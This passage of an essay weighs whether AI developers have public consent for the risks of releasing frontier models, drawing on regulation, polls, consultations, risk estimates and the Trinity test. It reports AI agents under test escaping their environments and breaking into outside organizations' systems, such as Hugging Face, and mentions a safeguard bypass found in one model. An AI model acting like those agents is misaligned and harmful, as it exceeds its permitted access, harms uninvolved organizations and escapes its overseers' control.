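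This is good evidence that a developer's own checks can stop a commercially important product weeks before launch. It is also evidence that the developer decides, since OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Jain described OpenAI's standard for models it delivers to users as extremely high, but a standard for delivery does not protect third parties from a model still being trained or tested.

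### What governments can already stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. That fairly describes the outside experts who evaluate models, but it understates the power of governments, as Anthropic found out in June.

On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said this forced it to take both offline for all users, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the problem, and company officials went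 to Washington to negotiate.

The government lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 went only to US organizations that the federal government had approved. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government.

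OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The administration had asked it to start with a small group of government-approved customers. OpenAI complied, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". This was formally a request that OpenAI might have refused, but the government had just forced a rival's products off the market, so OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused.

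President Trump also signed an executive order that set up a way for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the process when the Associated Press reported on it in July.

The European Union has gone further in law, though not yet in practice. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first try to settle the matter through talks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect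 on August 2, 2026, and that the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

By November the Commission had used its powers only to request information. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after their agents had attacked other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. But when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced further questions in November, she still described investigations as something the Commission could start. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the first step is always a request for information.

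The Commission's authority is also weakest at the stages where these incidents occurred. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court accepts the official's reading, the Commission can act against the developer after an escape, but the Act would still not protect organizations from the agents before one.

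Legislatures can also ban the sale of certain kinds of AI systems in advance, rather than leave every release decision to developers. An EU-wide ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban isn't aimed at frontier models in particular.

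American states have focused on making developers disclose what they do. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court.

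Even the state laws have an uncertain future. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override them have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a new version in November that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

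Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by December 1. They also mention a group of business leaders that wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. State and industry representatives were still arguing that week about whether Congress should override state laws at all. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a proposed three-year limit on state rules.

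Businesses that use the models also make some of the decisions. *Final Authority in AI Governance* argues that a developer doesn't know the circumstances of each task a customer gives its model, and so risks having "authority without consequence". A bank, for example, decides whether an AI agent may move a client's money, and has to answer for any mistake. Such decisions matter for many everyday harms, but they give the bank no control over what criminals elsewhere can do with the same model.

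So companies do not decide alone how frontier AI reaches the public. They come closest to doing so in training, internal use and testing, and are furthest from it in general release. But the argument requires only that a few people decide, whether or not they all work for companies. The Commerce Department allowed Fable 5 to return after a small group of officials negotiated with a small group of executives. Mythos 5 went only to organizations in the United States, but Fable 5 returned to users around the world. American voters could at least hold their government responsible at an election, while people in other countries could not.

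### Organizations that agreed to nothing

In 2026, AI agents under test or in training repeatedly entered the systems of organizations that had no part in the tests. The best-known victim is Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. ECO reports that more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models attacked it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

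After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' working systems. The models had reached the internet from a test environment that a contractor ran, so outsiders' safety had depended on that contractor as well as on Anthropic.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also named Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organizations that evaluate models. The agents had attacked several companies as well as websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

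These cases support the claim about exposure more directly than a forecast can. Hugging Face had not ordered the test, and neither it nor the people who rely on its platform could have refused to take part. A resident of Chandler could at least see a self-driving car coming down the street. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Nobody could have asked the people in danger for permission, because nobody yet knew about the danger.

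The incidents are much weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills millions. Unauthorized access to a company's computers is a real harm, but it falls far short of an AI system taking control from humans. The UN panel warned only that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

The public is exposed to many risks besides escaped agents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Users and other affected members of the public had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose models typically had 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly had 2. Developers therefore bear some risk from their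 own decisions, but for most of these dangers it is a different kind of risk from losing a job or savings.

### How large is the risk?

The same experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design. Assuming practical and cost-effective precautions, they lowered that estimate to about 12%, but still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

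These alarming figures rest on a broad definition of catastrophe, which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally serious damage in areas such as democracy and privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, so a very expensive AI failure could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The 21.5% figure is therefore not the chance that AI will kill a million people. The thresholds also may not be equivalent, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

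The figures also cannot simply be added together. A single cyberattack could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

The choice of experts may also have pushed the estimates up. Some had volunteered, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. They were specialists in AI risk, and according to the study, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do. On the other hand, the survey ended in November 2025, before the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere, so the experts could not take these into account.

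Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities for more extreme events. The Delphi study cites estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from tournaments that set a far higher threshold for catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths. It also cites a figure of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which was the median among AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. That tournament's superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, put the chance at about 0.4%.

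Some people who build the models give higher figures. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's methods of controlling AI, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger works directly on the technology, but his figure is his own judgment, not an official Anthropic estimate, and he has no record of similar events to check it against.

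| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the Delphi study, without new precautions | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| The same experts, with practical precautions | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | About 12% |
| Participants in forecasting tournaments | A far larger catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
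| AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 0.4% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |

The estimates differ so much partly because they are answers to different questions. Even the superforecasters and Hubinger, who both gave figures for extinction, had different periods in mind. But the superforecasters' period was longer, which should make their figure higher, and it is at least 25 times lower than Hubinger's, so they disagree about the risk itself.

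Even the lowest estimates may be high enough to support the argument from lack of consent. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would kill about a tenth of everyone alive, so a 0.01% chance of one gives the average person a one-in-100,000 risk of dying (0.0001 × 0.1). A 0.35% chance gives a risk of about one in 2,900. A threshold of one in 500,000 would still permit making toast, and both risks exceed it.

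A developer could object that these numbers cover the whole industry over several years, not one company's decision to release one model. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the argument is about the risk from a particular action. If 1,000 decisions contributed equally to a 3% chance of extinction, each would add about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. But most releases probably add almost nothing, while a few may add a great deal, and the people deciding may be unable to tell them apart.

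### Is talk of extinction a distraction?

Some critics think these estimates are part of the problem. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his view, AI executives use a new tactic of drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes the harms their products already cause look small and suggests that only they can control the technology.

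Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in work on new language models, but none of the executives who signed went on to pause. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and were concerned with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the executives' warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He also points out that the nuclear industry, which has a real history of disasters, always played down its risks.

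This is a good reason to distrust an executive who says his product might end the world and then asks to be left in charge of it, but a weaker reason to think the danger is negligible. Kayser-Bril himself presents the strategy partly as a guess about motives, and someone can exaggerate a real danger for profit. The superforecasters had no AI product to sell, and Coxon gave up his job when he made his accusation. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos also did not lead governments to leave the company alone, since the Commerce Department soon took two of its models off the market.

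Even someone who agrees with Kayser-Bril about extinction can accept that AI developers put other people at risk. Deepfake fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy already harm people who never chose to use the systems involved. But the complaint is then about present harms, some of which courts can already remedy. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she can sue the bank, and a court can order it to compensate her. She may need better enforcement of existing laws more than a vote on releasing the next model.

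## Has the public already agreed?

A developer accused of endangering people without their consent can reply that the public has already consented, since more than a billion people use AI products and governments allow companies to sell them. If either fact counted as consent, it would refute step 4 of the argument, the claim that the people at risk have not agreed. As with a patient's consent, the test is whether people knew about the risk, could refuse it, and agreed to that risk in particular.

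### What users agree to

Someone who opens a chatbot account accepts terms of service, which typically cover what she may do with the product, how the company may use her data, and how much it would owe her if something went wrong. Suppose she asks the chatbot about a rash and gets bad advice. The company can fairly argue that she accepted this risk if it had clearly warned her that its product makes mistakes and she could easily have called a doctor.

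Signing up for a chatbot doesn't show that a user accepted the risk of an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking a hospital. She probably knew nothing about the tests when she signed up. She also can't refuse the risk by closing her account, because she would be just as exposed afterwards. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The chatbot user has even less choice, because she has no way to escape the risk.

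Even if she accepted the risk with full knowledge, she could accept it only for herself. Two people can't make a contract that allows one of them to endanger a third. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In that survey, 49% said they use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Only 6% used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so if using it counted as consent, Anthropic would have the consent of about one American adult in 17.

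People also use AI without clearly choosing it. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Someone looking up a train time may read a summary only because it comes first, and people who don't know whether they have used a product can't have meant their use as agreement. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work, and an employee whose manager expects this may not feel free to refuse.

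Widespread use of chatbots does not show that people welcome AI as a whole. Among American adults, 49% use chatbots, and 63% of the same group said AI is advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% must both use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast. Holding that view while using chatbots is consistent, because a user who quit would lose the benefits without slowing AI down.

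### Buying as a kind of vote

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, doubts that the traditional view of how the market lets the public decide works for AI. In that view, companies build products, citizens decide whether these are worth the price, and governments occasionally step in to ban poisons or child labor. Governments can measure the harm from a poison, but if a chatbot nudges millions of people toward some opinion, nobody can trace the change back to its source.

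The traditional view has advantages. A company that can't find customers eventually has to stop, and a minority who want a product can buy it without persuading everyone else. But sales measure only what the product is worth to the people who buy it. Suppose 50 million people each pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and its development imposes an expected loss of $20 a year on each of a billion other people. The company takes in $12 billion a year and looks very popular, while the other billion people bear an expected loss of $20 billion.

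The billion people can't vote against the chatbot in this market, because refusing to buy it doesn't cancel anyone else's purchase. Customers could boycott the company to protect the people it endangers, and this might work if enough of them cared. But the safety of those people would then depend on the goodwill of customers, whom they can't control either.

### Governments that could have said no

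The defense from elected government is stronger, because a collective decision can authorize a danger that nobody can escape individually. Governments have the power to stop a release, as the US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic showed. AI executives have publicly warned of catastrophe for years, so legislators can't say they didn't know. If they still let the companies proceed, they have judged that the benefits are worth the danger, and their judgment binds citizens who disagree.

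Defenders can add that people in a free society don't normally need permission to do what no law forbids. Companies introduced the smartphone without a referendum, for example. If every new technology needed a vote, cautious majorities could block inventions that almost everyone would later be glad to have. Citizens who want stricter rules can elect candidates who promise them. On this view, someone who objects to OpenAI's releases should complain to Congress instead of OpenAI.

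If Congress had debated a licensing bill, with the best available estimates of the risk, and voted it down, Americans would have little reason to say that nobody had authorized the companies. But a legislature can also fail to act without deciding anything. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want to require licenses for frontier developers, but 30 of them will vote only for a strict bill and 30 only for a mild one. Both bills fail by 70 votes to 30, and developers still need no license even though most legislators wanted to require one.

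Legislators also can't approve something they haven't heard of. The European Commission learned from the press about some of the attacks AI agents carried out during tests, so its earlier silence didn't show that it accepted them.

An official decision to allow a model's release is better evidence of authorization than silence. When the Commerce Department allowed Fable 5 to return, an elected administration took some responsibility for the release. But the officials were dealing with a particular weakness in the model's safeguards, and they did not approve every danger it might pose. They also had no authority to accept risks for people in other countries.

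### Living with the models

Altman has a different account of how the public takes part. "Society and the model will evolve together," he said in a podcast interview covered in TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. In what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, watches how people use it, and takes what it learns into account in later versions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* links this process to public feedback on the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

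Gradual release does help inform people. Hardly anyone could have had an informed opinion about chatbots in 2021, but people who have used them for years know a good deal about what they do well and badly. They can complain, change their habits, and press for new laws while the models are still fairly limited. If a company worked in secret for a decade and then released a far more powerful system, people would have no time to do any of this. Altman also said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, so the public has had longer to adjust than he thought it would.

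However, people can adapt to something without having agreed to it. If a government builds a highway through a town without asking, the residents buy thicker windows and find new routes to school, and after ten years many of them might miss the road if it closed. We can infer very little from this about whether they would have accepted it beforehand. With AI, the developer decides what to release and when, and living with one model gives the public no way to stop the next.

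In the same interview, Altman criticized people who are so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He may be right that this is a bad trade. But he also said that people should "deeply control the future", and people who controlled the future could choose to make that trade.

People who use one model also learn mostly about that model. Häggström worries about abilities that might first appear in a later model. Gradual release would reveal these only if they developed slowly and showed up in ordinary use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so people would have learned little about that danger from talking to ChatGPT.

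### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Companies have also asked members of the public directly. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles for judging which of two answers is better. Anthropic's employees wrote the first one. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to come up with another.

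*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the public voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults, a nationally representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because trial runs without this filter had produced confused, irrelevant answers. Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and anything they considered hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275.

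To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the constitution. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other would score 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, and pass. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would score 0.475 and fail, even though most participants agreed with it.

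The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and language, but the one with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. It also answered some controversial questions more readily. When asked about claims that the moon landing was a hoax, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused.

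Public input thus had a measurable effect, but the organizers made the final decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements. The researchers set the cut-off so the new constitution would contain as many ideas as the old one, and they merged and reworded the statements. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists these choices and acknowledges the "outsized role" that developers play in selecting a model's values.

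Anthropic had no obligation to use the results in its products. In 2024 it used one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, in its Claude 3 models. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 does not mention the experiment.

### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI started a similar program in May 2023, offering ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) limits the program to how models behave, for example when a chatbot should give medical advice. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, and OpenAI did not intend to be bound by the results. It encouraged teams to choose questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. That approach makes sense for medical advice, but it steered teams away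 from asking whether OpenAI should release a model at all.

Many teams funded through OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single consultation is a poor basis for lasting permission. Some also found that the participants they recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, which could make the public look more favorable to AI than it is.

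For a follow-up in 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model it had instructed to apply the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports average agreement of about 80%. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

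OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly using AI. The company then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against its safety policy and existing product plans, and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check with the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### How to build it, or whether to

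A post on Obsolete, a site critical of the AI industry, dismisses Anthropic's exercise as little more than "market research". It argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether the machine should exist, but companies only ask people how they would adjust it. Anthropic's invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", did take the chatbot for granted. Helping to pick its rules doesn't show that people agreed to the risks of deploying it, just as choosing the color of a new incinerator doesn't show that residents agreed to its smoke.

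Defenders of these exercises can reply that limited input is better than none. People have to live with the way chatbots behave, whoever decided to build them, and the public's constitution made one model less biased. Researchers also learned how to run large consultations, and governments could use those methods for bigger questions. Asking the public whether to build AI is also hard. Sidley wants a vote on it but admits that he has no idea what question the ballot would include.

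This is a good reason to hold consultations, but they don't give permission for anything the organizers left out. Huang and colleagues say their study did not cover public input into governance decisions, and they worry that the study could do harm by distracting from that work. OpenAI likewise described its program as complementing government regulation, not replacing it.

The post on Obsolete also claims that the public would vote against building human-level AI, given the chance. That may be true, but it is a guess, and if a developer can't rely on hypothetical consent, its critics can't rely on this guess either.

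### What polls can show

Pollsters do ask people about the larger direction of AI. Gottfried and colleagues put these questions, among others, to their 5,119 respondents.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both, 13% not sure |
| AI's impact on the respondent personally over the next 20 years | 31% negative, 23% positive, 27% equally both, 19% not sure |
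| How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about the right pace, 16% not sure |
| What the increased use of AI will do to the security of personal information | 71% less secure, 3% more secure, 10% not much difference, 16% not sure |

These answers are mostly unfavorable, but none of the four questions is about whether companies should build or release more powerful models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might want a ban, a slower schedule, or only better safety tests.

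Even a poll that asked the right question could not record a refusal. A patient who tells an interviewer that she dislikes surgery has not refused her own operation, just as saying that she trusts surgeons would not count as agreeing to it. Her consent or refusal changes what the surgeon may do, but her answer to a poll does not, and she may give that answer in a few seconds without knowing much about the subject. In a survey of this size, each respondent also stands for roughly 50,000 American adults, none of whom chose that person to speak for them. Even if 63% had said that AI was advancing at the right pace, developers would not have had the public's permission.

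Polls are also useful as evidence against claims that people have tacitly agreed. A developer who treats silence as acceptance is making a claim about what people think, and when Pew asked them, most expressed unease about the pace. About six in ten also said they had little or no confidence in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*).

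Confidence in the government was no higher, and 67% of respondents had little or none in its ability to regulate AI effectively. These doubts make it harder to treat the government's inaction as the public's own choice, though they don't take away its authority.

Opinions also differ between countries. In June 2025, half of American adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of 24 other countries. One country's opinions therefore can't count as another's consent or refusal.

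### What developers say about their mandate

In 2016, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he were not involved himself, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" (quoted in Marcus, *Sam Altman, then and now*).

The world never got to elect that board. OpenAI's charter required its directors to represent the interests of "humanity", but until November 2023 the directors were three co-founders and three independent members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The board dismissed Altman that month. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits his quick return to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to employees whom OpenAI could not replace. The public had no vote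 on his dismissal or his return. Marcus contrasts the 2016 promise with the safety committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024, which included Altman.

According to The New Atlantis, Altman has also proposed that governments and international institutions write a document setting out what AI systems may and may not do. OpenAI made a more general commitment when it announced its grants in 2023, writing that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

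People at Anthropic have made similar admissions. Jack Clark, a co-founder, has called AI that depends on huge capital investment "anti-democratic", in a passage that Obsolete quotes. Amodei, who had already said that nobody elected him, wrote in September 2026 that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He has suggested some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, but he expects it to take years.

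These statements don't prove that developers lack a mandate, since companies can be wrong about whether they have one, and talking about democracy is good publicity. But the statements do make it awkward for the same companies to claim that the public has already agreed. Similarly, a surgeon who had told her colleagues that she still needed a patient's permission would struggle to argue later that he gave it by getting on the operating table.

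## Does the argument against rulers' wars apply to AI developers?

Kant objected to rulers who risked their subjects' lives in war without asking them, and several critics accuse AI developers of something similar. Häggström thinks it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. Émile P. Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Truthdig polemic, calls the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "a form of tyranny". According to The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, blames a "race to the bottom" in the industry for technologies that people can't govern.

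But unlike a government at war, a company can't conscript anyone or raise taxes, and it doesn't set out to kill people. Whether Kant's arguments apply to it depends on which features of a ruler's war made it wrong, and whether AI development shares them.

### The Trinity test

The first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, resembles both cases. A government carried it out during a war, but some of its scientists feared a technical accident that would have killed allies, enemies and neutrals alike.

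In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy from their fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, did some calculations and found this "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton recalled the two men wanting further experiments to rule out the danger. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first atomic bomb was tested in July 1945, so the estimates made ignition very unlikely but could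 not exclude it.

The report that Häggström quotes, by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, more than a year after the test. The people in charge can't have relied on it, though their wartime reasoning was probably similar. The three men compared the rate at which fusing nuclei would add energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons would remove it by giving off X-rays, to which the atmosphere is transparent. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, they found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

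But at the end of their report, which Nuclear Secrecy Blog reprints, they admitted a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with an accelerator and found that fusion was less likely than assumed in the report.

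Accounts differ on how large a risk the project's leaders thought they were taking. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) contrasts this with Bethe's later insistence that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, when physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. But he was defending his plans for a hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier by comparison.

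If Compton did use that figure, he was willing to accept an expected loss of up to about 7,000 lives (three in a million of roughly 2.3 billion people) on behalf of everyone alive. People in Sweden and Switzerland, which had stayed out of the war, had no part in accepting that risk. Neither did most Americans. Congress had declared war, but few of its members knew about the bomb. If Bethe was right to be certain, he took no chances with anyone's life, but his certainty doesn't excuse a colleague who believed there was a small chance of disaster and went ahead.

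Häggström likens OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to the 1946 report. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research. The wording is similar, but the physicists knew much more about their subject. They could calculate from established laws how hot air loses energy. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do, so they have less reason for confidence than Compton had.

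### When the decision-maker would die too

Kant argued that a king has little reason to avoid war because he can start one without giving up even his banquets. A rogue AI that killed everyone would also kill the developer's executives and their children. Defenders can therefore argue that developers have as strong a reason as anyone to avoid the worst outcome, and that Kant's argument doesn't apply to them.

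Even a dictator may dislike a danger that threatens him too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that scientists could control nuclear fission. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. But his reaction is weak evidence that a shared danger ever stopped a project, because Yiu attributes Germany's failure to pursue a bomb largely to logistics.

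People who face the same worst outcome may also differ in how much risk they would accept, because some stand to gain more than others. Suppose death counts as a loss of 100 for anybody. If AI succeeds, an ordinary person gains 2 from cheaper goods and better medicine, while the chief executive of the company that built it gains 30 in wealth, power and fame. With a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, the ordinary person's expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100, or −8.2, and the executive's is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100, or +17. If they considered only themselves, the ordinary person would refuse any risk above about 2%, while the executive would accept up to about 23%.

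Torres expects the gains to be extremely unequal, with an elite uploading their minds to computers and leaving everyone else behind. That is speculative, but the incentive problem requires only that founders gain much more than other people. If the gains were equal too, a selfish executive would accept roughly the same risks as everyone else, unless he liked taking risks more than they did.

Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Truthdig overstates this as a 25% chance that the technology might kill everyone. Still, he considers the danger large and continues to develop AI. He may expect great benefits or think that stopping would be worse, but fear for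 his own life has evidently not been enough to stop him. Some executives may not even feel that fear. In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, Tristan Harris and the podcaster Sam Harris discussed tech executives who are indifferent to the risk of extinction.

Disasters short of extinction spare some people and ruin others. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reports Tristan Harris's warning that AI could make the global job market collapse by that year. Even if he is wrong about the date, developers would profit from the layoffs, because employers who replace workers with AI pay the developers. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the developer may lose a lawsuit, but patients may die. Some AI executives are reportedly building bunkers. These would be little use against a superintelligent system that was trying to kill them, but might protect them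 from riots or a pandemic that other people had to face outside.

Nuclear testing did this kind of unequal harm. In 1954, American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and killed some, though the number of deaths is disputed. The United States governed the islands, but the islanders had no vote in its elections.

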